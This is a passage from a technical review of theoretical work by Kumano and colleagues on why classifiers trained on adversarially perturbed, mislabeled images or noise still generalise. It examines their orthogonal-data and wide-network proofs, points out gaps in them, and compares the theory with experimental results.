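For fixed target labels, Kumano and colleagues find that the two terms grow at the same rate. They consider this encouraging because the image term doesn't come to dominate as the data set grows. But terms of the same order can still differ by a large constant factor, which determines the outcome if the terms have opposite signs.

A simple case, which is not in the paper, shows what happens. Take N exactly orthogonal inputs of length R, half from each class, and give each the opposite label, t_n = −y_n. By symmetry all the weights are equal. Write û for the unit vector q/‖q‖. The image term is then −(R/√N)(û · z) and the perturbation term is ε(û · z), so the second network's decision is the sign of

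(ε − R/√N)(û · z)

The two networks classify every input differently if ε is below R/√N and identically if ε is above it. As in the linear model, this threshold is the distance from the training inputs to the first network's decision boundary.

The near-orthogonality condition nearly always keeps the budget ε below this threshold. Even with γ close to 1, it limits ε to less than about 0.18 R/√N, except in a narrow window around 2R/√N. (At exactly 2R/√N, the attack replaces each input with its mirror image across the boundary. Mirror images of orthogonal vectors are also orthogonal, so the theorem applies again and the second network succeeds.) The paper's explicit inequality, which must hold for every possible set of labels, is much stricter and limits ε to less than 1% of R/√N. Within that range, the second network in this example misclassifies every input that the first network classifies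 correctly.

An appendix to the paper tries to explain success with opposite labels by further assuming that each image is the sum of a robust part and a non-robust part, and that the first network uses only the non-robust parts. The attack then adds a weighted sum of non-robust parts, while the second network trains on whole images with wrong labels. For a clean input built from the non-robust parts of all the training images, the appendix gives the first network's score, q · z, as order √N and the competing sum from the mislabeled images as order 1, so the perturbations would outweigh the mislabeled images.

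The second estimate, of order 1, would be right for random labels but is wrong for opposite labels. With opposite labels, the sum from the mislabeled images contains the same non-robust overlaps as the first network's score, with the signs reversed. If the score is of order √N, this part of the sum is too, as the paper's proposition about fixed labels implies. The added assumption also conflicts with the theorem of Frei and colleagues, under which a network trained in this way uses whole images. The appendix disregards that conclusion for the first network but relies on it for the second.

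If we grant the assumption anyway, a condition on the perturbation budget can repair the argument in the orthogonal example. Suppose the non-robust part of each image has length σ and is orthogonal to every robust part. The threshold for inputs made of non-robust parts then falls from R/√N to σ/√N. Budgets above this lower threshold are compatible with near-orthogonality if σ is less than √(γ³/3)·R, a bound that is at most 58% of the image's length. The second network still learns the robust parts backwards, as it did the visible feature in the linear example, so its accuracy on complete images depends on how much weight it gives those parts.

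### Training on perturbed noise

The other main result replaces the natural images with random noise. Each of N′ noise images X_n has entries drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. Each image also gets a random target label and a perturbation computed from a first network trained on natural images. The second network is trained only on the perturbed noise images and their target labels.

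Using random noise instead of natural images removes two difficulties. Noise can't contain useful features by accident, while a photograph of a frog labeled "horse" might have a horse in the background. The noise is also independent of its labels and of the natural data, so the assumption about cancelling overlaps is no longer needed.

The second network's decision again depends on two terms. The perturbation term is unchanged, and a noise term, the weighted average of t_n (X_n · z), replaces the image term. This formula (Theorem 4.3) requires the perturbed noise images to be nearly orthogonal. Independent noise images in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal if there are few enough of them, roughly when d is larger than N′². The budget can be at most of order √(d/N′), up to logarithmic factors.

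Theorem 4.4 bounds both terms for any input z whose score q · z is at least of order 1. The noise term is at most of order √d/N′, and the perturbation term is at least of order d/√(N′N), up to logarithmic factors. If d and N′ are large enough and there are at least as many noise images as natural ones, the second network agrees with the first with probability at least 99.99%. An appendix extends the result to Gaussian and similar noise.

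The stated size of the noise term is too small. For a fixed z, each product X_n · z is typically of order √d and has a random sign, so the average of N′ of them is of order √(d/N′), which is √N′ times larger than the theorem states. The proof bounds the sum of the squared products by order d² and multiplies it by squared weights of order 1/d². The result should be of order 1, but the proof uses 1/d. The conclusion still holds in a weaker form, with the perturbation term larger than the noise term by a factor of √(d/N) rather than √(dN′/N).

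Corollary 4.5 applies the result to the natural training images. The first network fits these images, and |q · x_n| is of order 1 for each of them, so the perturbation term has the correct sign by a comfortable margin. Under the theorem's conditions, the second network classifies the entire natural training set correctly with probability at least 99.99%. With the corrected noise term, this result also requires d to be much larger than N.

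The orthogonal example gives a rough idea of how accuracy depends on each quantity. If the natural images are orthogonal and have length R, the perturbation term on a natural training image is εR/√N in the correct direction. The noise term has a standard deviation of R/√(3N′), because the entries of the noise have a variance of 1/3. The second network's accuracy on the first network's training images is therefore about

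Φ(ε √(3N′/N))

More noise images and a larger perturbation budget both help. More natural images make the task harder, because each one accounts for a smaller share of the perturbation. With N = 1,000, N′ = 100 and ε = 0.78, the formula gives 67%, close to the 65% that Kumano and colleagues measured on synthetic data with those values. The theorem does not cover that experiment, so the match suggests that the mechanism is more general than the proof.

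The theorem applies only when ε² is at most about γ³d/(9N′). At this maximum, the formula becomes Φ(√(γ³d/(3N))), which does not depend on the number of noise images. Adding noise images averages away more of the noise but also lowers the maximum perturbation size for each image, and the two effects cancel.

The corollary is the most striking result, because the second network receives information about the natural images only through the perturbations. But it concerns the images on which the first network trained, so the perturbations could have carried a record of those particular images without any pattern that helps with new ones. For new images, the relevant result is agreement with the first network, and the requirement that q · z be at least of order 1 matters more. Kumano and colleagues call this requirement mild, but for a random input unrelated to the training data, q · z is only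 of order √(N/d), which is far below 1 when d is much larger than N. The theorem therefore applies to inputs that the first network classifies with a clear margin, although its final sentence states that the networks agree for every z.

### Other kinds of perturbation

The derivation so far uses Euclidean length as the measure of perturbation size and the linear boundary as the target. A further appendix changes both. Under either change, the perturbation is still built from a weighted sum of the training images, and the second network's decision still splits into two terms.

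**Sparse perturbations (L0).** The attacker may change only k of the d entries and picks those where q is largest in absolute value. Since q is the same for every input, these are the same k positions in every image. For an input that overlaps weakly with all the training images, the perturbation term is of order √(dk/N), and with random labels the image term is at most of order d/N. The paper says this shows that perturbations of a few pixels contain enough class features for generalization. However, the appendix assumes that k is a fixed fraction of d, and its growth rates imply that the perturbation term dominates only if k is much larger than d/N. With 10,000 dimensions and 100 training images, k must be well over 100, so the proof doesn't cover perturbations of only a few pixels.

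When the perturbation is limited per entry (L∞), the attack moves every entry of the input by ε, up or down according to the sign of the matching entry of q and the target label. The perturbation is no longer a weighted sum of images, but its entries have the same signs as one. For this case, the appendix assumes that N grows in proportion to d, and near-orthogonality then limits ε to order 1/√d. For an input that points along q, the perturbation term is of order √d, while the image term stays at order 1. Random training data could not satisfy these assumptions, because near-orthogonality would require d to grow much faster than N.

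Real attacks follow the gradient of the network, since nobody can compute the weights λ_n in practice. For this network, the gradient at a training input is still a weighted sum of training images with the correct signs, but it gives more weight to images of the input's true class. The attack therefore uses two directions, one for each class, instead of the single direction q. The conclusion is the same as before for inputs that overlap weakly with many training images. Attacking the exponential or logistic loss instead of the network's output doesn't change the direction. This extension matters most for comparison with experiments, where Kumano and colleagues used gradient attacks.

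### How restrictive the conditions are

The near-orthogonality condition becomes harder to satisfy with every added training example. For inputs of equal length, it requires the cosine of the angle between any two of them to be at most γ³/(3N). With 1,000 images and γ close to 1, every pair must be within about 0.02 degrees of a right angle. Photographs fit this condition poorly because raw pixel values are never negative, so two pictures that aren't mostly black usually have a large positive inner product. Subtracting the average image helps, but pictures of similar scenes remain correlated.

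There is also an absolute limit on the number of training examples. Arrange the inner products of all the inputs in an N by N matrix, with the squared lengths on the diagonal. The near-orthogonality condition implies that N × p is at most R_min²/3, because γ is below 1 and R_min is no larger than R_max. The off-diagonal entries in any row therefore add up to less than a third of R_min², while the diagonal entry is at least R_min². A matrix whose diagonal entries outweigh the rest of their rows in this way is invertible. It follows that the inputs are linearly independent, and a space of d dimensions has room for at most d linearly independent vectors. Hence

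N ≤ d

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in 3,072 dimensions, and MNIST has 60,000 in 784, so neither full data set can satisfy the condition, and no preprocessing within those dimensions can change that. Linear independence also means that a linear classifier can fit any labeling of the training set, including a random one, so the theorems describe a regime in which wrong labels are always easy to fit.

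For random data, the limit on the number of examples is much lower than d. Frei and colleagues show that Gaussian inputs are nearly orthogonal with high probability if d is at least of order N², up to logarithmic factors. In 3,072 dimensions, a set of Gaussian inputs typically violates the condition once it has around eight examples, even with γ close to 1. Frei and colleagues describe CIFAR-10 as not high-dimensional in the relevant sense.

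The restriction on the budget ε is just as important. Kumano and colleagues note that the theorems require ε to be of order √(d/N), whereas in practice it is usually of order √d. If an attacker may change each pixel by a fixed amount, the L2 budget grows with √d regardless of the number of training images, but in the theorems it has to shrink as the training set grows. The orthogonal example with random labels permits a budget of at most about 0.15 R/√N. If one could apply this formula to CIFAR-10, where an image with pixel values between 0 and 1 has an L2 norm of at most 55, the budget would have to be below 0.04, whereas Ilyas and colleagues used 0.5.

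In that example, the allowed perturbations move a training image at most about 15% of the way to the first network's decision boundary, so they never change its prediction. In the image experiments, however, the perturbations were large enough to change the first network's predictions.

The proof requires γ to be above zero. The right-hand side of the near-orthogonality condition shrinks with γ³, so it vanishes for the ordinary ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. Frei and colleagues conjecture that the boundary may not be linear in that case. They also prove that the boundary is linear only in the limit of infinite training time. For training with finite steps, they prove only that the weight matrix stays close to a very simple one, in networks with a smoothed leaky ReLU and small starting weights.

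Kumano and colleagues name the simple network and the orthogonal training data as their main limitations, and they single out the resulting limit on the perturbation budget. They present the work as a first justification of perturbation learning. In a follow-up paper, they drop the orthogonality condition and instead assume a very wide network.

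## What is proved for very wide networks on arbitrary data?

In their second paper, Kumano and colleagues write the trained network's output as an explicit sum over the training inputs. They can do this because training changes each hidden unit of a very wide network only slightly. They conclude that the second network gives the same answer as the first on any input that meets three conditions. The theorems apply to any training data, but how many inputs meet the conditions depends heavily on the data. The proof also omits a term that can matter for ReLU networks when the training images resemble one another.

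### The setting

The network again has one hidden layer and two classes, but its m hidden units now have biases:

f(x) = Σ_i a_i φ(w_i · x + b_i)

All weights and biases start as independent Gaussians with mean 0. The variance is 1/d for the entries of w_i, 1 for the biases b_i, and 1/m for the output weights a_i. Gradient flow trains w_i and b_i, while a_i stays fixed. φ is again the leaky ReLU, but its slope γ for negative inputs can now be zero, which gives the ordinary ReLU that the orthogonal-data proof had to exclude. The second network g has the same design but its own independent starting weights, so any later agreement between the two must come from the training data.

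The loss can be any differentiable function of −y f(x) that never decreases. The two main theorems on agreement use the simplest choice, −y f(x) itself, which Kumano and colleagues call the identity loss. The linear calculation used it too. This loss has no minimum, so the output keeps growing during training. Training can stop at any time, written T_f for the first network and T_g for the second. In practice, these times correspond roughly to the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

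The attack is a single gradient step of length ε towards the target label t_n:

r_n = ε t_n ∇f(x_n) / ‖∇f(x_n)‖

Here ∇f(x_n) is the gradient of the first network's output with respect to the image. The second network trains either on the perturbed images, as pairs (x_n + r_n, t_n), as in the original experiment, or on the perturbations alone, as pairs (r_n, t_n), to test whether they are enough by themselves. In both cases, the growth rates below assume that inputs have a length of order √d, as they do when their entries are of order 1.

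### Lazy training

For the identity loss, the weights of hidden unit i change at the rate

dw_i/dt = (a_i/N) Σ_n y_n φ′(w_i · x_n + b_i) x_n

where φ′ is the slope of φ, either 1 or γ. Write h_i(z) = w_i · z + b_i for the number that the unit passes to φ when the input is z. Its starting value is of order 1, however wide the network is. During training it moves by at most about d T_f/√m, because a_i is of order 1/√m and the inner products x_n · z are at most of order d. In a wide enough network, this movement is too small to change the sign of h_i(z) for most units. Since φ′ depends only on the sign, most slopes stay as they were at the start.

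The network still learns a great deal. The contribution of each of the m units to the output changes by only about d T_f/m, but these changes add up to about d T_f.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call this regime lazy training, meaning that the model behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights throughout training. They attribute it to the scale of the output rather than to width itself. A two-layer network with smooth units becomes lazy as its width m grows if the factor in front of each unit shrinks more slowly than 1/m. Here that factor is of order 1/√m, so the network becomes lazy. If the factor were exactly 1/m, the weights would still move noticeably at any width.

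With the slopes frozen, the training equation is easy to solve. Each unit's final weights are its starting weights plus a fixed combination of the training inputs:

w_i(T_f) ≈ w_i(0) + (a_i T_f/N) Σ_k y_k φ′(h_i(x_k)) x_k

Substituting this into the network gives, apart from the random starting output and a small contribution from the biases,

f(z) ≈ (T_f/N) Σ_k y_k [ Σ_i a_i² φ′(h_i(x_k)) φ′(h_i(z)) ] (x_k · z)

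One factor a_i comes from the training rate and the other from the output layer. As the width grows, the random sum in square brackets converges to its average, which the paper calls Φ(x_k, z).

The proof requires the width to exceed d² times the square of the total training time, up to constant and logarithmic factors:

m > C d² (T_f + T_g)²

For CIFAR-10-sized images, d² is about 9.4 million, so even a total training time of 1 requires millions of hidden units. The result holds for "any training time" only if longer runs use wider networks. With a loss such as the logistic loss, the required width can grow more slowly, because the loss derivative shrinks once the network fits the training data. Kumano and colleagues report that a width of about 100 was enough in their experiments on Gaussian data, so the required width appears to be far larger than necessary.

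### The similarity weight Φ

The definition of the weight is

Φ(x, x′) = E[ φ′(w · x + b) φ′(w · x′ + b) ]

where w and b are the random starting weights of one hidden unit. (This function of two inputs is unrelated to the Gaussian probability Φ(s) in the accuracy formulas of earlier sections.) For the ordinary ReLU, the slope is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not, so Φ(x, x′) is the probability that a random unit is active on both inputs. Similar inputs activate many of the same units and have a larger Φ.

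The paper gives only upper and lower bounds on Φ and mentions its connection to a known function, the arc-cosine kernel. *Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification* (2011) explains that this kernel measures similarity by the inner product of two inputs after a network of threshold units has transformed them. An exact formula for the ReLU appears in *Neighborhood Sampling Does Not Learn the Same Graph Neural Network* (2025), where the average product of slopes is (π − θ)/2π. In the present setting, θ is the angle between the two inputs after each has received one extra entry, √d, to account for the bias. A short calculation extends the formula to the leaky ReLU:

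Φ = γ + (1 − γ)² (π − θ)/2π

For inputs of length √d, the weights come out as follows.

| Pair of inputs | ReLU (γ = 0) | Leaky ReLU (γ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Orthogonal | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Opposite | 0.25 | 0.56 |

So Φ is always positive here and varies by at most a factor of two. As γ approaches 1, Φ approaches 1 for every pair, and the network becomes linear.

### The direction of a perturbation

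Theorem 3.3 describes a single perturbation. With the identity loss, and with high probability over the random starting weights, r_n is parallel to

(T_f/N) Σ_k y_k Φ(x_n, x_k) x_k + ξ_n

The first part is a weighted sum of all the training inputs, each multiplied by its true label. The remainder ξ_n has length of order 1, up to logarithmic factors. For other losses, each training input is also weighted by its loss derivative summed over training, so inputs the network fits slowly get larger weights.

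The proof starts with the gradient of the network at x_n, which is the sum of a_i φ′(h_i(x_n)) w_i(T_f) over all units. The starting weights w_i(0) contribute a random vector of bounded length, which becomes part of ξ_n. The learned part of w_i(T_f) contributes the training inputs, and the products of slopes again average to Φ.

As in the orthogonal-data proof, the perturbation is a weighted sum of signed training inputs. The weights λ_k in that proof were unknown and the same for every image, but here they are explicit and differ from image to image. In a perturbation computed for a photograph of a frog, training images that resemble the photograph get somewhat more weight.

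The theorem also suggests why perturbations might align better with the data in higher dimensions and after longer training. The weighted sum can have length of order T_f √d, while the remainder stays at order 1. But the sum reaches that length only if the signed inputs share a common direction. If they are orthogonal, its length is of order T_f √(d/N).

In the orthogonal case, the training data can't be recovered from one perturbation, because rotating all the training images around the direction of their weighted sum gives a different orthogonal data set with the same sum. Kumano and colleagues say that one perturbation contains all training data and labels without loss of information, which is too strong if it means that the data can be recovered.

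### When the two networks agree

Two functions determine the result. The first is the trained network's approximate output divided by T_f:

f̂(z) = (1/N) Σ_n y_n Φ(x_n, z) (x_n · z)

The second describes what the second network learns from the perturbations:

ĝ(z) = (1/N) Σ_n Φ(x′_n, z) G_n(z), where G_n(z) = (1/N) Σ_k y_k Φ(x_n, x_k) (x_k · z)

Here x′_n is the second network's training input, either r_n or x_n + r_n. The target label cancels out of G_n, as it did in the linear model.

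According to Theorem 3.3, each G_n is a linear function of z whose direction is the gradient of the first network at training image n. The second network therefore averages N linear approximations of the first network, one from each training image, with somewhat more weight on those from images similar to z.

Theorem 3.4 covers training on the perturbations alone, with the identity loss and random target labels. For any input z, the two networks give the same answer with probability at least 1 − δ if

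1. |f̂(z)| > C (1 + 1/T_f)
2. |ĝ(z)| > C (1/T_f + (√d/ε)(1/T_g + 1/√N))
3. f̂(z) and ĝ(z) have the same sign.

C stands for constant and logarithmic factors, which may differ between the two lines. The small constant δ appears only in those logarithms.

The first two are margin conditions, which require z to be far enough from the boundaries f̂ = 0 and ĝ = 0 that the neglected terms, such as the networks' random starting outputs, can't change the sign of either prediction. The third, the agreement condition, is the most substantive because it requires the averaged linear approximations to classify z the same way as the first network.

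Theorem 3.5 covers training on perturbed images. The first and third conditions stay the same, with x′_n = x_n + r_n in the formula for ĝ. The second becomes

|ĝ(z)| > C (1/T_f + (√d/ε)(1/T_g + S(z)/√N))

where S(z) is the root mean square of x_n · z + 1 over the training set. This new term bounds what the second network learns from the images themselves. With random labels their effects mostly cancel, which leaves a sum that shrinks as 1/√N.

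### Dimension, data, budget and time

Kumano and colleagues conclude that a larger input dimension d consistently helps, while the other quantities help only up to a point. If inner products between images grow in proportion to d and mostly agree with the labels, then |f̂| and |ĝ| also grow in proportion to d. With a perturbation budget ε of order √d, the right-hand sides of the conditions for perturbations alone stay constant. Longer training shrinks the 1/T_f and 1/T_g terms toward zero, but it doesn't reduce the constant in the first condition or the term that depends on N. A larger budget also can't compensate for a first network that has barely trained.

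Sample size matters much more when the images are present. S(z) can be of order d, so the image term can grow at the same rate as ĝ, and only a larger N or ε shrinks it relative to ĝ.

They also say the margin conditions require perturbations of order √d or more, which matches common practice. The inequality for perturbations alone is easier to satisfy. If |ĝ| is of order d and both training times are at least 1, any budget well above 1/√d is enough. This makes sense because the perturbation doesn't have to outweigh an image, so only its direction has to be right.

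For perturbed images, the budget must exceed a multiple of √(d/N) even in the most favorable case, where every inner product agrees with its label. The orthogonal-data proof works only for budgets up to this order, so the two proofs cover largely different budgets.

The dimensions of CIFAR-10 give an idea of the scale. With a ReLU, |ĝ(z)| is at most a quarter of the average of |x_n · z|. If we set C to 1 and ignore the terms with training times, the second condition then requires

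ε > 4 √(d/N) = 4 √(3,072/50,000) ≈ 1.0

Ilyas and colleagues used a budget of 0.5, which suggests that the theorem would not cover an experiment with their budget even if the network were wide enough. The comparison is rough because of the hidden factors and because their networks were deep and had ten output classes.

Part of the reason is that the proof must cover any data, so it assumes the longest possible gradient, of order T_f √d. The perturbation has a fixed length, so it contains a smaller fraction of a longer gradient. For orthogonal inputs, the gradient is shorter by a factor of √N, and a much smaller perturbation budget would be enough.

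### Target labels that follow a rule

Theorems D.17 and D.18 in the appendix generalize both results to any choice of target labels and any permitted loss. For perturbations alone, the choice of labels hardly matters. With the identity loss, the only change to the second condition is that an average no larger than 1 replaces 1/√N. Training can work even if every target label is +1, because every perturbation then points in a direction that the first network associates with class +1. The second network learns to score inputs higher along those directions and lower on the opposite side.

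For perturbed images, the size of the following quantity replaces S(z)/√N in the second condition:

M(z) = (1/N) Σ_n t_n Φ(x′_n, z) (x_n · z + 1)

This is what the second network learns from the images paired with their target labels. If all labels are opposite, t_n = −y_n, and the perturbations are small, then M(z) is close to −f̂(z). It no longer shrinks with N, so the condition becomes roughly

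|ĝ(z)| > C (√d/ε) |f̂(z)|

As γ approaches 1, f̂ and ĝ become equal and this condition reduces to ε > C √d. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, the length of a completely white image. In the linear model, training with opposite labels succeeded once the budget exceeded the average distance of the training inputs from the decision boundary, which can be far smaller than √d. The general theorem uses the worst-case value of that distance instead, so it covers opposite labels but guarantees success only for perturbations as large as the images. It doesn't explain why deterministic relabeling works with small perturbations.

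### From leaky ReLU to ReLU

Kumano and colleagues give a condition that is easier to interpret than the agreement condition and implies it:

|Σ_n y_n (x_n · z)| / max_x Σ_n λ(x_n, x) |x_n · z| > (1 − γ)/(1 + γ)

The maximum is over the training inputs and z, and λ is a number between 0.34 and 1 that depends on the two inputs. The left-hand side measures how consistently the signs of the inner products with z match the labels. It is large if z has positive inner products with nearly all training inputs of one class and negative ones with nearly all of the other. It is close to zero if the signs match the labels for half of the training inputs and not for the other half.

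As γ approaches 1, the right-hand side falls to 0, so any input with a nonzero sum meets the condition. Both f̂ and ĝ become the average of y_n (x_n · z), which is the score of the linear classifier w from the earlier calculation. The agreement condition then holds automatically, and only the margin conditions remain.

For inputs of length √d, the exact formula for Φ gives a simpler test of whether f̂ and every G_n have the same sign. The test compares the sum of the positive values of y_n (x_n · z) with the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones. The signs agree whenever one sum is more than 2(1 + γ²)/(1 + γ)² times the other, where this factor is the ratio of the largest possible Φ to the smallest. The factor is 2 for the ReLU, 1.11 for γ = 0.5, and 1 in the linear limit.

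So with a ReLU, agreement can fail when the evidence is more evenly balanced. Differences in Φ can give the first network a curved boundary, and averaging the network's linear approximations may lose the information in that curve. The four-cluster example from the orthogonal-data section shows this if each cluster shrinks to a single point. Let class +1 consist of copies of μ₁ and −μ₁, and class −1 of copies of μ₂ and −μ₂, where μ₁ and μ₂ are orthogonal and have length √d.

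For the ReLU, f̂ equals

(1/4)(0.50 − 0.25) d = d/16

at both μ₁ and −μ₁, and −d/16 at both μ₂ and −μ₂. A wide network in high dimensions therefore classifies all four points correctly, which no linear classifier could do.

The score for class +1 rises away from the center on both sides, so the first network's gradient points along μ₁ at μ₁ and along −μ₁ at −μ₁. The perturbation for μ₁ with target +1 is therefore identical to the perturbation for −μ₁ with target −1. With random target labels, every perturbation occurs equally often with each label. A second network trained only on the perturbations can learn nothing from them, even though the first network classifies every point correctly.

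This doesn't contradict Theorem 3.4, because ĝ is zero and the second condition fails. A leaky slope doesn't help, because the signed training inputs sum to zero. Training on perturbed images avoids the ambiguity, because each image shows which side of the center its perturbation belongs on. The formula for ĝ then has the correct sign at all four points.

### A term missing from the proof

The formula for the first network's output leads to a different gradient from the one in Theorem 3.3. The output is approximately a sum of terms y_k Φ(x_k, z)(x_k · z), and z appears twice in each. By the product rule, the gradient of one term is

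y_k [ Φ(x_k, z) x_k + (x_k · z) ∇Φ(x_k, z) ]

where ∇Φ is the gradient of Φ with respect to z. Theorem 3.3 contains only the first part. The second part has a length of up to order √d, the same as the first, so it doesn't fit into a remainder of order 1.

The proof loses this part by assuming that at most a fixed multiple of √m hidden units change sign. But the starting values h_i(z) spread over a range of order 1, and training can move them by d T_f/√m, so up to about d T_f √m of the m units can change sign, far more than the proof assumes. These units make up a vanishing share of a very wide network, and because their values are close to zero, they hardly affect its output. Their effect on the gradient, however, doesn't vanish as the network gets wider, because each has an output weight of order 1/√m and their contributions reinforce each other.

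The size of the missing part depends on the data. For a ReLU network without biases and two inputs of equal length at an angle θ, the second part of the gradient is cos θ/(π − θ) times as long as the first. This ratio is about 24% at 60 degrees and zero at 90 degrees. The missing part also disappears as γ approaches 1, because Φ becomes constant. So Theorem 3.3 is reliable for nearly linear networks and for inputs with small inner products, but less so for ReLU networks trained on photographs, whose inner products are usually large.

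A similar problem affects the second network when it trains on perturbed images. Theorem 3.5 assumes the target labels t_n are random signs independent of the weights Φ(x_n + r_n, z). But the perturbation r_n depends on t_n, so the weights do too, and the contribution of the images doesn't average out completely. For strongly correlated images, the remainder can be of the same order as ĝ.

The proof also makes a smaller error. The perturbation formula divides by the length of the gradient at x_n, and the proof moves this length outside the sum over n as if it were the same for every image. This can't change the sign of ĝ if all the G_n(z) have the same sign.

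The main idea still holds after these corrections. The gradient of Φ(x_k, z) at a training image x_n is a combination of x_k and x_n, so the perturbation is still a weighted sum of training inputs. But the weights differ from those in the theorem, and the weight of x_n doesn't necessarily have the same sign as its true label. A corrected agreement condition would need more terms, and we can't tell from the published inequalities how often strongly correlated data would meet it.

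### What "any data distribution" means

Kumano and colleagues describe their result as the first theoretical support for perturbation learning on realistic data distributions. The theorems apply to any training set in the sense that one can always write down f̂ and ĝ and check the conditions. But they apply to one input z at a time, and the share p of test inputs that meet the conditions can be anything from 0 to 1. The two networks agree on average on at least (1 − δ)p of the test inputs.

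Two kinds of Gaussian data from the paper's experiments show how much p can vary. In the first, each entry of an input of class y has mean 0.3y and variance 1. For a ReLU network and a typical new input, |f̂(z)| is about 3 when d = 100 and about 30 when d = 1,000. As the paper says, the first margin condition becomes easier to meet as the dimension grows.

In the second, the entries have mean 0 and the labels are random. The terms of f̂ then mostly cancel, and for a new input z, f̂(z) is a random number with a standard deviation of about (1/3)√(d/N), which is one third when d = N = 10,000. Even if C were 1 and training time unlimited, the condition |f̂(z)| > 1 would hold for only about 0.3% of new inputs. The theorem is still true for such data, but it applies to almost no new inputs. Increasing the dimension d helps only if d grows faster than the number of training inputs N.

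Like the orthogonal-data proof, these theorems are about agreement between the networks, so the second network's accuracy on clean images also depends on the first network's accuracy.

### How the two proofs compare

Both proofs cover two classes and one hidden layer, trained by gradient flow with fixed output weights. They differ in most other respects.

| | Orthogonal-data proof (ICLR 2024) | Wide-network proof (NeurIPS 2024) |
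|---|---|---|
| Training inputs | Nearly orthogonal, before and after perturbation | Any |
| Main attack | Exact attack on the linear boundary | One gradient step on the network |
| Budget ε | At most of order √(d/N) | Any, but the margin condition favors large values |
| Training time | Infinite | Any, but longer training needs more width |
| Loss | Exponential or logistic | Any differentiable, non-decreasing loss |
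| Biases | No | Yes |
| Activation | Leaky ReLU | ReLU or leaky ReLU |
| Width | Any | Of order d²(T_f + T_g)² for the identity loss |
| Starting weights | Any | Random Gaussian |

Kumano and colleagues call the new assumptions substantially milder, except for the width. The table mostly supports this, but the older proof doesn't need the agreement condition. In that proof, they showed that the first network has a linear boundary, so every perturbation points along the same line. The wide network's boundary can be curved, so agreement has to be checked for each input.

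The assumption of lazy training also means that the proof may not describe the networks people use. Chizat and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on a task in 100 dimensions whose correct answers came from a network with three hidden units. The trained network did worse on new data as they increased the scale of its starting weights, which made training lazier. In their experiments, standard deep image networks also lost accuracy in the lazy regime and did no better than some classical linear methods. Chizat and colleagues think lazy training is unlikely to explain the success of deep networks on difficult tasks. The networks in the original experiment were ordinary deep image classifiers, so they probably learned in a way that this proof doesn't model.

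Kumano and colleagues acknowledge that their framework covers only low-level features, by which they mean the training inputs x_n themselves. In a lazy network, the hidden units keep nearly the same random weights throughout training, so they never become detectors for patterns such as fur or wheels. A perturbation in this theory is a weighted sum of raw images. Deep networks build up more abstract features layer by layer, and researchers generally think that attacks on them exploit those features. Kumano and colleagues suggest that a proof for deeper networks might capture a broader range of features.

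## Do trained networks behave as the theorems predict?

On artificial data, small networks follow the theory closely, even far outside the conditions of the proofs. Results on images are mixed. Random relabeling works better than deterministic relabeling, as the theory implies. But deep networks usually learn much less from perturbed noise than from perturbed images, even though noise should be easier.

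### Recovering random labels from noise

Kumano and colleagues tested their result about perturbed noise on networks with one hidden layer. In place of natural images, they used 1,000 noise inputs with 10,000 entries each, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and gave each input a random label. The first network learned all the labels. They then drew fresh noise inputs, perturbed each towards a random target with an L2 budget of 0.78 (about 1% of an input's length), and trained a second network on the perturbed inputs.

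The original labels were random, so the first network had no general pattern to learn. "Accuracy" is the share of the 1,000 memorized labels that the second network recovered without seeing any of the original inputs. The table shows the results when Kumano and colleagues changed one quantity at a time. The estimates come from a formula explained below.

| Quantity varied | Values | Measured accuracy | Estimate |
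|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension d | 100; 500; 1,000; 10,000 | 63%, 69%, 80%, 99% | 62%, 76%, 83%, 99% |
| Perturbed noise inputs N′ | 1; 10; 100; 10,000 | 52%, 54%, 65%, 99% | 52%, 55%, 66%, 99% |
| Original inputs N | 1,000; 2,000; 5,000; 10,000 | 99%, 98%, 90%, 80% | 99%, 96%, 87%, 79% |
| Budget ε | 0.01; 0.05; 0.1; 0.78 | 51%, 59%, 67%, 99% | 52%, 61%, 71%, 99% |

Second networks trained on noise without perturbations stayed between 47% and 50%.

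The estimates are a new calculation, which treats both networks as the averaging rule of the linear model. The previous estimate for perturbed noise, Φ(ε√(3N′/N)), assumed exactly orthogonal original inputs. Random inputs overlap slightly, and allowing for this gives

accuracy ≈ Φ( ε√(d/N) / √(ε² + d/(3N′)) )

Under the second square root, the ε² term comes from overlaps between the original inputs, and the d/(3N′) term comes from the fresh noise. Adding perturbed inputs shrinks only the noise term, so accuracy can't exceed Φ(√(d/N)), which is 62% for 1,000 original inputs in 100 dimensions. A linear rule in 100 dimensions can't fit 1,000 random labels, but the first network, whose boundary can curve, fit them all.

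The theorems cover none of these experiments. In the main setting, two original inputs typically have an inner product of about 33 in absolute value, while near-orthogonality allows at most about 1. The 99% result also violates the requirement that d exceed N′², here 100 million. The results still match the estimates closely, which suggests that the cancellation of target labels holds much more widely than the proofs establish.

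Other perturbations gave similar results. An L∞ budget of 0.03 also reached 99%, and Gaussian noise in place of uniform noise gave 97% with the L2 attack. Very sparse (L0) perturbations contained some information about the labels, but not much. When the attack could change the chosen entries by any amount, accuracy was 51% with one changed entry out of 10,000, 64% with ten and 93% with 500.

One of the sparse results doesn't fit the linear explanation. In 100 dimensions, changing five entries gave 90%, far above the 62% limit of the averaging rule. The second network probably copied some of the first network's curved boundary, which the orthogonal-data theory does not describe.

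### Digits, clothing and photographs

Kumano and colleagues also ran the experiment with deep convolutional networks on ten-class image data. They used a six-layer network for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), and a much larger WideResNet for CIFAR-10. When they relabeled images at random, they drew each target from the nine wrong classes. Deterministic relabeling gave each image the next class as its label. In the noise experiments, they drew random targets from all ten classes.

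| Data set | Attack | Images, random | Images, deterministic | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L2 | 92.9% | 38.4% | 27.9% |
| MNIST | L∞ | 89.1% | 10.3% | 31.9% |
| MNIST | L0 | 28.4% | 0.71% | 33.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | L2 | 54.8% | 25.1% | 30.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | L∞ | 61.4% | 22.9% | 26.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | L0 | 10.5% | 1.31% | 26.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 77.1% | 42.8% | 10.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 77.2% | 51.5% | 9.74% |
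| CIFAR-10 | L0 | 54.9% | 16.8% | 9.87% |

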